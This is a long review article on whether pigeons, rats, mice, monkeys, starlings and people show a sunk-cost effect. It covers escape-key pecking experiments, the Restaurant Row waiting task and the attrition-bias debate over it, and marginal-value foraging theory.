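Biologists who watched wasps, birds and fish could rarely say exactly what an animal stood to gain by carrying on or giving up. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed this work in 1999 and concluded that it contained no clear case of a sunk-cost effect in any animal other than humans. Wherever an animal seemed to be acting on past investment, they could explain its behavior by its future prospects. They argued that human adults show the effect because they learn a rule against waste and apply it too widely, as when someone sits through a dull film to avoid wasting the ticket and wastes the evening as well. In their view, young children and animals do not show the effect, because they are less likely to follow abstract rules. They also thought that animals respond more closely to the actual consequences of their actions.

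This explanation is easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets how much work each option takes. If the effect depends on a rule about waste, a pigeon should quit a losing task once it has enough experience with the results of quitting.

### Ten pecks without food

Navarro and Fantino published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. A hungry pigeon could peck at two lit buttons, called keys. The food key delivered grain after 10 pecks in half of the trials, 40 in a quarter, 80 in an eighth, and 160 in the remaining eighth. One peck at the escape key ended the trial and started another, with a new peck requirement drawn at random.

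A pigeon that has made 10 pecks without getting food must have drawn one of the larger numbers. It has 30, 70 or 150 pecks left, so finishing the trial will take

30 × 1/2 + 70 × 1/4 + 150 × 1/4 = 70

more pecks on average. A new trial takes only 45 on average, even if the pigeon finishes it whatever the number. The best policy is to quit every trial that hasn't paid after 10 pecks. The pigeon then needs two trials for each reward on average, which comes to 20 pecks at the food key and one at the escape key.

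*Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect* (Macaskill and Hackenberg, 2012) describes an experiment by Navarro and Fantino with four pigeons. At first, the food key changed color whenever a pigeon passed a number of pecks that could have brought food but had not, and none of the pigeons persisted. When Navarro and Fantino removed the color changes, three of the four began to finish every trial.

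The color change affected neither the number of pecks the birds had already made, which was 10, nor the number they would need if they went on. A pigeon that goes on does best to try for the 40th peck and quit if no food comes. That plan takes 41 pecks on average until the next reward, compared with 22 for quitting at once. A sunk-cost bias would make a pigeon persist only if it counted each past peck as nearly two future ones (a λ of 1.9 in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues), and such a pigeon should persist with the color change too. A simpler explanation is that without the color change most of the birds did not recognize when the trial had turned bad.

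A bird that misses this point may soon do better by continuing. After 30 pecks, it has an even chance of food at the 40th. Going on to 40 and quitting if no food comes takes 21 pecks on average, one fewer than quitting immediately. A pigeon that cannot tell 10 pecks from 30 therefore gains less from the escape key than it would in the ideal calculation.

### When quitting is clearly better

Navarro and Fantino's pigeons also quit without signals when persisting took enough extra pecks. With requirements of 5, 50, 100 and 220 pecks, finishing a trial took an average of 44 more pecks than restarting and finishing the next one, and the birds used the escape key. With the original requirements, the difference was only 24 pecks.

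In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) varied more systematically how many extra pecks a pigeon needed if it persisted. They kept the smallest requirement at 10 pecks and changed the others and their probabilities. In the condition that most favored quitting, a pigeon needed 47 pecks per reward if it always finished and about 17 if it always quit after 10. In the condition that least favored quitting, the figures were 45 and 30. All four pigeons sometimes finished trials they should have quit, mostly when the two figures were close. When they quit, they usually did so after 10 to 20 pecks, slightly late. For two of the three birds in the full analysis, the ratio between the two figures predicted persistence better than any other measure, including the absolute difference. No measure significantly predicted the third bird's behavior.

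Macaskill and Hackenberg then made the food key flash after each number of pecks that could have produced food but had not. In 10 of 13 comparisons, the birds persisted less, and they quit closer to the 10th peck. But they sometimes quit more in conditions where finishing was the better choice, which should not have happened if the flashing only helped them judge their prospects. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest that the pigeons may have pecked the escape key partly to get away from a light they associated with a lot of work. Signals may therefore reduce persistence for reasons other than reducing uncertainty.

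Their last experiment provides better evidence that pigeons can judge when to quit. Food came after 10 pecks in 10 percent of trials, after 20 in 70 percent, and after 200 or 300 in the rest. A pigeon that quit after 10 pecks would need 109 pecks per reward, one that always finished would need 65, and one that quit after 20 would need only 24. The two pigeons tested continued past 10 and quit soon after 20, even without signals. One never finished a long trial once its behavior had settled, and the other finished 2 percent of them in a single condition. Both quit despite having made twice as many pecks as they needed to make before quitting in the earlier experiments.

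### Learning that quitting pays

These pigeons' history helps to explain their performance. In the other 2012 paper, Macaskill and Hackenberg gave six pigeons, including the same four, Navarro and Fantino's original numbers without signals. Five persisted. One of the five began to quit when Macaskill and Hackenberg doubled all the numbers, and it kept quitting when they restored the originals. The other four persisted even when the numbers were four times as large, so that finishing a trial took 99 more pecks than quitting it and finishing the next one. In that condition, some sessions reached their 75-minute limit before the birds had earned the usual 40 rewards, so persisting may also have reduced the food they earned.

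Macaskill and Hackenberg then lowered the smallest requirement to 10 while leaving the others at 160, 320 and 640. Once the four pigeons had learned to quit, they were less likely to persist in some of the conditions where they had persisted before. They quit consistently even after the experiment returned to the original requirements. Ten unrewarded pecks were the same investment before and after this training, so the size of the investment cannot explain why the birds changed.

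Macaskill and Hackenberg conclude that pigeons persist by default when quitting has only a small advantage or the right moment to quit is hard to recognize. This default can sustain itself, because persisting always ends in food and a bird that almost never pecks the escape key has little chance to learn that new trials usually bring food sooner. The pigeons that kept finishing very long trials may not have learned this, in which case they over-persisted without a sunk-cost effect.

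### Rats and monkeys

Rats also persisted too long in a version of the task with two levers, where the reward was diluted condensed milk. In 40 of the 60 trials in a session, the milk came after 10 presses. In the other 20, it came after a number of presses that ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the condition. Always quitting after 10 presses takes 15.5 presses per reward, so quitting saved work at every tested requirement of 30 or more. But the eight rats finished almost 90 percent of the longer trials when these required up to 40 presses, and about half when they required 50 or more. When rats quit a 100-press trial, they typically did so after about 30 presses.

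The rats may not have had time to learn, because each condition lasted only two sessions. A more serious problem is that the rats' sessions ended after 60 trials, however many rewards they had earned, while the pigeons' sessions usually ended after 40 rewards. A rat that always finished received 60 portions of milk, and a rat that quit every longer trial received 40. With longer trials of 40 presses, the extra 20 portions took 580 more presses, or 29 each. A hungry rat could well find that worthwhile. In an earlier experiment with three requirements, rats quit the longest trials more often when short trials were common, which suggests that they cared about more than the total amount of milk. But the total may still have influenced them, so the rats' persistence is weak evidence of a mistake.

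In the same series of experiments, rats quit less often when they had to press the escape lever twice instead of once. The second press adds future effort, but very little compared with the dozens of presses that quitting could save. Small obstacles to leaving may therefore produce a lot of persistence that has nothing to do with past investment.

Julia Watzek and Sarah Brosnan studied sunk-cost behavior in capuchin monkeys and rhesus macaques in 2020. The monkeys earned food by keeping a cursor on a moving target, without knowing at the start how long they would have to track it. The longer they had already followed the target, the more likely they were to complete the trial. A signal that more tracking was necessary weakened this effect but did not eliminate it, so uncertainty seems to explain only part of the monkeys' persistence. However, a monkey that has followed the target for longer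 may also be closer to the end of the trial, and in that case even a monkey that ignored its past effort should be more willing to continue.

### Completing thirty pecks

The effort of switching was also a problem in an experiment Watanabe published in 2009, because the pigeons had to move to reach the other key. Three of the four preferred to finish a 30-peck requirement they had begun, although switching keys would have given them food after fewer pecks.

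In *Sunk Cost* (2012), Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe made the two options equally easy to reach. Eight pigeons began pecking a center key whose color meant that food required 30 pecks. After 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 pecks, this key went dark and two side keys lit up. The pigeon could complete the 30 pecks on the side key with the original color or switch to the other, which always required 15. When both options required 15 more pecks, the birds stayed with the original color 71 percent of the time. When staying required 20 pecks, they still stayed 44 percent of the time.

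The birds might have confused 15 pecks with 20, so a later experiment made the decision easier. The alternative now required only 10 pecks, which was never more than the pigeon had left. Four new pigeons began on a green side key, and after their initial pecks they had to peck the center key once before choosing between green and red, which put them equally far from both options. With no initial pecks, all four preferred the 10-peck option to the 30-peck one. After 10 pecks, they went back to green to make the remaining 20 on 71 percent of trials, although with so few birds this was not significantly different from chance. They went back on 89 percent of trials after 15 pecks, and on 96 percent after 20 pecks, when both keys required 10 more.

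Zentall emphasizes in a later review that pigeons show this bias even when the results of staying and switching are unambiguous. This fairly describes the experiments with the 10-peck alternative, because a bird did not need to count its pecks to know that red was at least as good. Neither uncertainty about which key was better nor the effort of moving to it can easily explain why the birds chose green. But the rise from 71 to 96 percent does not show that a larger investment strengthened the preference, because each peck a bird had already made also left it with one fewer to make.

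### Past work that predicts nothing

Pattison and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more pigeons, split into two groups of four. The first group had the same rules as before and produced the same results. For the second group, the number of pecks still required on green was drawn at random from 10, 15, 20 and 30, regardless of how much the bird had already done. These pigeons strongly preferred the red key however much they had already invested.

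Pattison and colleagues included this second group to check that pigeons do not simply prefer a requirement that varies. It also comes closest to a proper test for a sunk-cost effect, because past work varied while the expected future work stayed the same. On average, green required 18.75 more pecks. Birds in the first group had a similar number left, 20, after making 10 pecks, and they chose green on 77 percent of trials. The two groups chose differently even though they had done the same amount of work and expected to do almost the same amount more. The preference for red was so strong that it could have hidden a small effect of past work, and four birds is a small sample, but past work alone was clearly not enough to make a pigeon stay.

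The groups differed in whether past work had brought food closer during training. In the first group, each peck on green brought food one peck closer. These birds may have learned to treat past work as a sign of progress and kept relying on it even when red was better. In the second group, the initial pecks did not reduce the number still required, so the birds had no reason to learn this. In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) also attribute the bias to experience, in what they call a preliminary test. In their training trials, pigeons never received food after working on the less demanding option but sometimes did after working on the more demanding one.

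White and Magalhães (2015), in *The sunk cost effect in pigeons and people*, propose that within-trial contrast can explain the bias. On this view, food seems better when it follows harder work, as in experiments where animals prefer rewards they worked harder to get. But the pigeons in the second group had also worked before choosing green, and on average they needed more pecks in total to get food from it. So contrast alone should have made green attractive to them too.

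A 2006 experiment by De la Piedad, Field and Rachlin gives some evidence on the other side. Pigeons worked at a key where food arrived at unpredictable times, so staying longer did not make food more likely to come soon. According to Macaskill and Hackenberg, the longer the pigeons had already spent at this key without food, the longer they tended to continue. This looks more like a sunk-cost effect, but the pigeons themselves determined how long they had spent there. If a pigeon was more inclined to stay on some occasions than on others, its long visits would mostly come from those occasions.

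The experiments suggest that Arkes and Ayton's explanation is incomplete, because pigeons can persist when quitting would be better for them, without any verbal rule about waste. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody had shown a sunk-cost effect in animals. To test that claim, an experimenter could assign the initial number of pecks at random and use a different color for each number still required, so that a pigeon would not need to judge the remaining work from what it had already done. If it still stayed more often after 20 pecks than after 10, with the same color showing and the same alternative available, neither uncertainty nor progress toward the goal would explain the difference. The Restaurant Row task, in which mice and rats wait for food while a signal shows how much time remains, meets some of these conditions.

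## Mice, rats and people waiting on the Restaurant Row task

In the Restaurant Row task, a mouse or rat runs around a maze past four feeding sites, called restaurants, which offer food pellets of different flavors. It visits them in a fixed order, and at each one the pitch of a tone indicates how many seconds it would have to wait for a pellet. The animal has a limited time to collect food, so waiting at one restaurant leaves less time for the others. Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018), in *Mice learn to avoid regret*, compare this to choosing which line to join in a food court during a one-hour lunch break.

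In the same year Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues at the University of Minnesota used the task and a matching one for people to compare sunk-cost behavior in mice, rats and humans. Earlier experiments had given people and animals very different tasks, and Smithsonian Magazine reported that rodents and birds had shown the behavior inconsistently across studies. On Restaurant Row the pitch also falls as the wait runs down, so the animal can hear how much time is left.

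### Accepting an offer and waiting it out

Each restaurant has an offer zone and a wait zone. When the animal enters the offer zone, it hears a tone that signals the delay, which is drawn at random from 1 to 30 seconds. It can skip the offer by walking on to the next restaurant. The countdown starts only when the animal enters the wait zone, and the animal gets the pellet when the countdown ends. It can leave at any moment before then, but it loses the offer and has to move on.

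*Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* (Durand-de Cuttoli, Issler and colleagues, 2025) describes how mice learn the task. The mice have 30 minutes a day to earn most of their food, which comes in chocolate, banana, grape and plain flavors. In the first week, every delay is one second. The longest delay then rises in steps to 5, 15 and 30 seconds, so food becomes much scarcer and the mice have more reason to be selective.

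People do a matching computer task called Web-Surf. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021), participants had 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four categories. A download bar shows the delay but starts moving only when the person accepts the offer, and the person can quit before it finishes. The 2018 study tested 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 students on versions with both stages.

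A subject usually accepts delays shorter than some threshold and skips longer ones, and the threshold depends on the flavor or type of video. If a rat's threshold for banana pellets is 18 seconds and it accepts a 25-second offer by mistake, it should leave at once and try the next restaurant. But after it has waited 7 seconds, only 18 remain, a delay it would normally accept, so from then on it should stay.

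### Ten seconds left

The main analysis compared waits that had the same time left but differed in how long they had already lasted. For example, a rat has 10 seconds left after waiting 5 seconds on a 15-second offer or 15 seconds on a 25-second offer for the same flavor. A forward-looking rat should be equally likely to finish either wait. Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and people were all more likely to finish when they had already waited longer. A university announcement, *Sticking with the wrong choice* (2018), presented this as evidence of "an evolutionary history to the flaws that make us human".

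A rat with an 18-second threshold should finish both of these waits, so a difference between them would not show that it was losing food by staying. Staying is a mistake only while more than 18 seconds remain, which can be true for at most the first 12 seconds of a wait. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data along with later experiments and found that past waiting mattered mostly when the remaining delay was above the subject's usual threshold. This difference was significant in five of six data sets, all except the original group of 65 students.

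Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect. Subjects often hesitated there, which used up the same limited time as waiting. If they had counted all the time they put into an offer, those that hesitated longer should have been more reluctant to quit later, but they were not. Sweis and colleagues concluded that time spent begins to count only once a subject has committed to an offer, and that accepting an offer and quitting a wait depend on different decision processes.

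Hesitating in the offer zone wastes time, because a subject could decide in the wait zone while the countdown runs. Yet mice and rats spend more time in the offer zone as they gain experience. Redish and colleagues suggest that the animals may do so because quitting is difficult once they have started to wait.

### Who is still waiting after fifteen seconds

The experimenters chose the delays at random, but the subjects decided which waits to begin and when to quit. A rat that has waited 15 seconds with 10 still to go has accepted a 25-second offer and then stayed for 15 seconds. It is more likely to do both when it is especially hungry or especially wants that flavor. Waits that have already lasted a long time may therefore include a larger share in which the rat was highly motivated and would probably have finished regardless of the time already spent.

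Ott, Masset and colleagues raised this objection in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022). They call the problem attrition bias, a term from clinical trials, where a treatment can appear more effective than it is if the patients who drop out differ between groups. On this task, subjects tend to quit the waits they were less willing to finish, so they look more committed in the waits that remain.

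Suppose subjects begin 100 waits, 50 for rewards they are keen on and 50 for rewards they are lukewarm about. Every five seconds, they quit 5 percent of the remaining waits in the first group and 40 percent of those in the second. These percentages never change, so the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the chance of quitting any individual wait.

| Time already waited | Keen waits left | Lukewarm waits left | Quit in the next 5 seconds | Finish if 10 seconds remain |
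|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.0 | 50.0 | 22.5% | 63% |
| 10 seconds | 45.1 | 18.0 | 15.0% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 40.7 | 6.5 | 9.8% | 83% |

At the start, the overall quit rate is the average of 5 and 40 percent, or 22.5 percent. After 20 seconds, most of the lukewarm waits have ended, so the overall rate is much closer to the 5 percent of the keen waits. The last column follows the analysis of Sweis and colleagues and shows the chance of finishing with 10 seconds left, for offers of 10, 20 and 30 seconds that each begin with the same mix of waits. That chance rises from 63 to 83 percent as the time already waited increases from 0 to 20 seconds.

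The mix usually differs between offers, which makes the bias larger. If subjects skip half of the lukewarm 30-second offers, their chance of finishing once they have waited 20 seconds rises from 83 to 86 percent.

Comparing each animal only with itself does not solve the problem, because the same rat may be keener on one lap than on the next. The human results have a further source of bias. Each person's single session gave too little data to analyze separately, so the researchers combined everyone's waits. Patient people would then make up a growing share of those still waiting, even if no individual's keenness varied.

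### A rational agent that looks biased

Ott and colleagues built a simple model to show that a forward-looking agent could produce the pattern. In their example, an economist joins a long line for coffee only on mornings when she wants it enough. Her motivation fluctuates while she waits, and she leaves if it falls too far.

The model expresses this motivation as a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds. At each offer, the agent's starting willingness W₀ varies randomly around its threshold, and it accepts a delay of O seconds if W₀ > O. Its willingness then drifts up or down at random each second. After t seconds it quits if

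W < O − t.

The agent compares the time left, O − t, with how long it is now willing to wait. The time already spent plays no separate part in the decision. If two waits have the same time left and the agent is equally willing to continue them, it is equally likely to finish either one, whatever the original delays were.

Ott and colleagues simulated a million offers with a threshold of 18 seconds. The standard deviation was 5 seconds for starting willingness and 3 seconds for the drift each second. The results had the same general pattern as the data from mice, rats and people. With these settings, the agent accepts about 73 percent of 15-second offers, and its average starting willingness on those it accepts is 20.3 seconds. It accepts only 8 percent of 25-second offers, with an average starting willingness of 27.3 seconds. The agent therefore starts its waits on longer offers with considerably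 higher willingness, even before it quits any of them.

Some variation of this kind is hard to avoid. Real subjects sometimes accept an offer and then quit, which a subject with constant preferences would never do, because it learns nothing new about the offer after accepting it. Unless they quit through lapses unrelated to how much they want the reward, those still waiting after 15 seconds will tend to want it more than those that began. However, this does not show how much of the observed effect comes from attrition. Ott and colleagues acknowledge that the effect grows somewhat more strongly with time in the data than in their model, and do not claim to explain every aspect of the behavior.

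They also point out that the analysis of the monkeys that tracked a moving target could have the same bias, because those monkeys also decided when to quit.

### The reply

In an early version of their reply, *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans* (2021), Redish, Sweis and colleagues rejected the model as incompatible with the results from several variants of the task. In the 2022 version, Redish and colleagues agreed that the model contains an attrition bias and produces a pattern like the one in the data, but argued that the bias does not cause the pattern.

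Their main evidence comes from changing the model. When they made the agent accept every offer, initial willingness varied less with the time waited, but past waiting still predicted finishing at least as strongly. Across 36 combinations of the two kinds of variation, the strength of the sunk-cost pattern had no linear relationship with their measure of attrition and depended mainly on how much willingness drifted during the wait.

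Their measure of attrition covered only differences in starting willingness. But even if an agent is equally willing at the start of every wait, its willingness will rise during some waits and fall during others. It will tend to quit the waits in which its willingness falls, leaving those in which it has held steady or risen. Ott and colleagues had already noted that this kind of attrition is enough to produce the pattern. It also explains why the pattern depends so much on drift. The simulations therefore show that the pattern does not require differences in starting willingness, but they do not rule out attrition during the wait.

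The level of willingness at which the agent quits falls every second, so the agent becomes less likely to quit as time passes. Redish and colleagues also argue that this builds a sunk-cost effect into the model. But the level falls because the reward is getting closer. With 10 seconds left, the level is 10 seconds whether the agent has waited for 5 seconds or for 15.

Keeping the quitting level fixed at the original delay reduced the pattern, and raising the level by one second every second reversed it. But an agent with a rising level is not forward-looking. With 10 seconds left, an agent that has waited 5 seconds would quit if its willingness fell below 20 seconds, and one that has waited 15 seconds would quit if its willingness fell below 40 seconds. Such an agent is biased against continuing waits it has already spent a long time on, and this bias is strong enough to outweigh the effect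 of attrition.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Redish and colleagues define sensitivity to sunk costs as commitment that grows with the time spent, and by that definition the model agent is sensitive to them. But the time it has spent is not what makes it stay longer.

### Comparing the model with the animals

A more direct test is whether the model fits the behavior of real animals. Redish and colleagues estimated how much each mouse or rat's starting willingness varied, based on how consistently it accepted offers below its threshold. They then compared the strength of its sunk-cost pattern with simulations, and did the same for how its chance of finishing depended on the time left when it had only just begun to wait.

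In every group, at least one of these features differed significantly from the model's prediction. For the mice, the strength of the sunk-cost pattern did not differ significantly, but the effect of the time left did. Two of the three rat groups differed on both.

This is good evidence that the simple model is incomplete. It is weaker evidence against attrition, because attrition can occur in any model where willingness varies and less willing subjects tend to quit. For instance, willingness might change with hunger over the session instead of drifting by the same average amount each second. A model that included such changes could fit better without assuming that time already spent waiting itself affects willingness.

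Variants of the task also leave the question open. Kazinka and colleagues tested 259 people on the usual video task and 280 on a version in which they also had to watch for a button changing color. The second group did not show the sunk-cost pattern. Redish and colleagues suggest that past waiting affects people only if they pay attention to the countdown. But Ott and colleagues point out that the second group quit less than 4 percent of the unattractive offers they had accepted. With so few people quitting, the group still waiting after 15 seconds is almost the same as the group that started, so there is little attrition to produce the pattern.

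In another variant, each site had a different delay that stayed the same all day, so the rats could predict it after one lap. The sunk-cost pattern was weaker than with random delays, and the rats were more consistent in which delays they accepted. This consistency suggests that their willingness to wait varied less, which would reduce the effect of attrition.

In versions without an offer zone, past waiting begins to matter only after several seconds. Redish and colleagues think the animals use these seconds to decide whether to accept the offer, and that sunk costs build up only afterward. But subjects in these versions do not quit during the first few seconds, so any effect of attrition would also be delayed.

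Redish and colleagues also tested whether the first few seconds after an animal decides to stay count toward the sunk-cost effect. Their analysis suggested that they do for mice but not for rats. The evidence is weak because the rat result depended on excluding one unusual data point, and the preferred curve for the mice explained only slightly more of the variation than a straight line did.

Attrition can explain the direction of all these differences between variants, but this doesn't prove that it explains their size. Researchers could test whether it does by fitting one model of changing willingness to all the variants together and checking whether time already spent waiting still improves the model's predictions.

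### What the offer zone can show

The lack of an effect in the offer zone at first seems to favor Sweis and colleagues, because if long waits only show that a subject is keen, long stays in the offer zone might be expected to show the same. Ott and colleagues reply that a long hesitation need not mean the subject will be more willing to wait, since it may be distracted, not very motivated or facing a difficult choice. In the model, willingness starts to drift only after the agent accepts an offer, which Redish and colleagues agree might explain the difference between the zones.

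The result does rule out a simple sunk-cost effect in which subjects try to avoid wasting any time they have spent on an offer, because they would then count the seconds in the offer zone too. If past time has an effect, it must depend on something about having committed to wait. One explanation that Redish and colleagues consider is that the countdown itself becomes attractive because it regularly comes before the reward. Another is that quitting means admitting a mistake, which seems larger the longer the subject has waited.

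The effect is concentrated in bad deals, but this evidence is equally ambiguous. Redish and colleagues list it among the observations that simple drift models cannot explain, yet in their own simulations, Ott and colleagues' model also produces a larger effect when the remaining delay is above the threshold. Subjects also finish most waits that have little time left, so past waiting can make less difference there.

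### Changing the brain or changing the wait

Experiments on the brain support the idea that accepting an offer and later quitting the wait depend on partly different processes. Durand-de Cuttoli and colleagues used a virus to make neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice produce LINC00473, an RNA molecule that does not code for a protein. Earlier work had found less of this RNA in the prefrontal cortex of women with depression. LINC00473 changed how the mice reconsidered offers in the wait zone but not their initial decisions in the offer zone. The effects, including those on the sunk-cost measure, differed between males and females.

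This does not show that past waiting itself influenced the mice, because females with LINC00473 quit a larger share of the offers they accepted, and a change in quitting usually changes attrition too. The same problem affects earlier findings that mice more resilient to stress showed greater sensitivity to sunk costs. Those mice may give more weight to time already spent waiting, or their willingness to wait may vary differently.

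Ott and colleagues propose changing the countdown instead. At an unpredictable moment during the wait, the experimenter would replace the remaining delay with a randomly chosen one. Researchers could then compare subjects that have the same delay left but have already waited for different lengths of time. In simulations, this removed the sunk-cost pattern from the forward-looking agent but not from an agent whose willingness to wait rose by one second for every second it had waited.

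The simulations assume that a new delay resets the subject's willingness to wait. But a hungry rat will probably still be hungry after the tone changes. If the rats still waiting after 15 seconds are hungrier than those still waiting after 5, hunger alone may make them more likely to finish the new delay, and the attrition bias will remain.

Preventing subjects from quitting early would avoid this problem. Ott and colleagues mention a simpler version of their experiment with no initial offer, where subjects hear a delay only after waiting for a random time. An experimenter could keep the exit closed until then. Each rat would wait either 5 or 15 seconds before the exit opened, and then have 10 seconds left. The 5-second and 15-second waits would include the same mix of eager and reluctant rats, and ten extra seconds would hardly affect a rat's hunger. If the rats that had waited longer were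 still more likely to finish, attrition could not be the reason.

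## Why staying longer after a costly journey is not a sunk-cost effect

A rat that gives up a wait on the Restaurant Row task has to walk to the next restaurant, so how long it should wait depends on what it could get elsewhere. Wild animals face a similar choice when they feed in patches, such as berry bushes, that they gradually empty. In a field experiment that Alejandro Kacelnik published in 1984, parent starlings collected mealworms for their chicks from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each new worm. When the dispenser was farther from the nest, the birds took more worms per visit. A bird that ignored every past flight would have done the same, so the larger loads don't show that the starlings were making up for the long flight.

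### When to leave a patch

The biologist Eric Charnov explained this in 1976 with the marginal value theorem. According to the theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate it can achieve in the long run. Suppose that all patches are alike, that g(t) is the food a forager has collected after t minutes in a patch, and that each journey takes T minutes. A forager that always stays t minutes earns food at the rate

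R(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

This rate is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

The left side is the patch's yield at that moment, and the right side is the average yield with travel time included. Another minute in the patch raises the average as long as the patch yields more than the average, and lowers it once the patch yields less.

Suppose that a patch gives 100t/(t + 10) units of food in t minutes. After t minutes, it is yielding 1000/(t + 10)² units a minute. The forager should leave when this rate falls to its average rate including travel, which happens at t = √(10T) for a journey of T minutes. With 10-minute journeys, it should stay 10 minutes and collect 50 units, an average of 2.5 units a minute including travel. With 40-minute journeys, it should stay 20 minutes and collect 66.7 units, an average of 1.11 a minute.

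The last journey and the next one take equally long in this example, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Now suppose that a detour stretches one journey from 10 minutes to 40, and the forager knows that later journeys will take 10 minutes as usual. It can still earn 2.5 units a minute by moving on at the usual time, so it should leave after 10 minutes. If it stays for 20, the extra 10 minutes bring in 16.7 units instead of 25. If the last journey took 10 minutes and all later ones will take 40, it should stay for 20. The longer stay therefore depends on the cost of future travel. (Strictly, it depends on the average of many future journeys, because a forager that stays longer to put off a single long journey still has to make it.)

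An experimenter can therefore test for a sunk-cost effect by lengthening one journey unexpectedly while leaving the animal's expected future travel unchanged.

### Starlings on random journeys

Kacelnik's field experiment could not separate the effects of past and future travel, because the distance stayed the same throughout a session. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues separated them in the laboratory in *Starlings exploiting patches* (1990). Six starlings had to fly between two perches before they could use a feeder. Each journey required either 5 or 60 flights, chosen at random with equal probability, so the length of one journey did not predict the length of the next. At the feeder, the first five portions of food came after a total of 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 hops on a perch. A bird could leave at any time, which reset the feeder.

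The birds would have earned food fastest by taking the same number of portions after every journey. Instead, all six took more after a long journey, which is the pattern a sunk-cost effect would produce. The average increase was 0.7 to 0.9 portions, depending on which journeys had come before the long one, but those earlier journeys had no detectable effect of their own.

Cuthill and colleagues first considered whether digestion could explain the longer stays, since a longer journey gives a bird more time to empty its crop. If so, birds that ate a lot on one visit should have eaten less on the next, but they tended to eat more. In a second experiment, six other starlings could get up to five portions per visit, at five hops each, and then nothing more. On more than 85 percent of visits, they took all five and left at once, and whether they took all five did not depend on the length of the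 last journey. This counts against digestion but not against a sunk-cost effect, because a bird reluctant to leave would also have taken all five. Better evidence against a sunk-cost effect is that the birds kept hopping after the last portion more often when the journey had been short. A bird trying to justify a long journey should have done the opposite.

One explanation Cuthill and colleagues favor is that the starlings predicted future travel mainly from their most recent journey. If the birds had used only that journey, their stays after long and short journeys should have differed more than they did, so they may have combined it with earlier experience. Suppose the journeys in the example above take 10 or 40 minutes at random, with an average of 25. The best stay is then always 15.8 minutes. A forager that gives equal weight to the last journey and the long-run average will expect 32.5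 minutes of travel after a long journey and 17.5 after a short one, so it will stay for 18.0 and 13.2 minutes respectively. The last journey affects its choice only by changing its estimate of the next, although in the starling experiment the last journey did not help predict the next.

Outside the laboratory, recent travel may be a better guide to how long to stay than average travel. If journeys become longer or shorter as conditions change, a long journey suggests that another one now would also be long, and staying in the patch gives conditions time to improve. Cuthill and colleagues compared strategies numerically across a wide range of changing environments and found that responding partly to the last journey did better overall than relying on the average.

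The experiment still cannot rule out a sunk-cost effect, because a long journey both required more effort and gave the birds a reason to expect more travel. Cuthill and colleagues suggest using lights to signal how long future journeys will be. If starlings that understood the signal still stayed longer after a long journey, a mistaken forecast could not explain it.

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) summarizes later experiments, which gave mixed results. In 1992, Kacelnik and Todd found that pigeons also responded to their last journey instead of the average. But in a 1994 experiment by Cuthill and colleagues, again with varying journeys, 11 of 12 starlings stayed as long as the theorem predicted.

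### Animals that stay too long

Even when journeys don't vary, many animals stay longer than the theorem recommends. Nonacs reviewed 26 studies that tested its numerical predictions and found that behavior differed from the prediction in 23. The animals usually stayed too long in 19 of these and usually left too early in only two. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed 4 to 157 percent too long on average. This over-persistence need not have anything to do with past costs.

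Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, tested several possible causes of overstaying. Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press gave them less than the one before. A rat could leave by poking its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber, then use a fresh lever after a delay that represented travel. The rats broadly followed the theorem, staying longer when the delay was 30 seconds than when it was 10, but they made about 3.4 presses too many in each patch. If they had been trying to make up for past travel, this excess should have grown with the delay, but it differed by only 0.3 presses between the two delays, which was not significant. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* provides stronger evidence against this explanation. It studied a large, genetically varied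 group of rats, which stayed too long when travel delays were short and left too early when they were long.

Staying slightly too long also reduces an animal's intake only a little. In one of Kane and colleagues' conditions, the first press gave 90 microliters, each later press gave 8 less than the one before, and every press and every journey took 12 seconds. The best policy is to leave after four presses. Leaving after six reduces a rat's intake by 4 percent, while leaving after two reduces it by 8 percent. An animal that can't time its departure precisely therefore loses less by aiming too late than too early. Such imprecision seems to be common. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* reports that leaving times varied greatly in both species, in a pattern consistent with a partly random decision to leave.

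Kane and colleagues also found evidence that the rats undervalued delayed rewards. When they doubled all the rewards and all the delays, the rate of reward at each point did not change, but the rats stayed 1.9 presses longer. A fixed dislike of leaving would not explain this, since it should matter less when a new patch offers more. In another experiment, every press took 15 seconds in total, and the sugar water came either immediately or after 3 seconds. The rats left 2.3 presses earlier when they had to wait for it, although they could earn just as much per minute.

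The rats might have stayed too long because they paid too little attention to the time after a reward. To test this, Kane and colleagues lengthened the delay after each reward from 3 to 12 seconds for another group of eight rats. These rats left 1.4 presses earlier, as they should have, and the amount by which they overstayed did not change significantly, so they were not simply ignoring the time after a reward. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which weights short-term and long-term rewards separately, was the model that best fit all the experiments. This model does not include what a rat has already spent. In it, a rat stays too long because the next reward in its current patch is closer than the better rewards in a new patch.

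Other work on rats gives more weight to the cost of leaving. In *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012), rats ran around a circular track with three feeders, each with a delay that stayed the same throughout a session. The rats would have earned the most by waiting only at the feeder with the shortest delay, but they nearly always waited through the middle delay too, and often through the longest. Models based on shorter time horizons, settling for good enough options, and reinforcement learning did not match this behavior.

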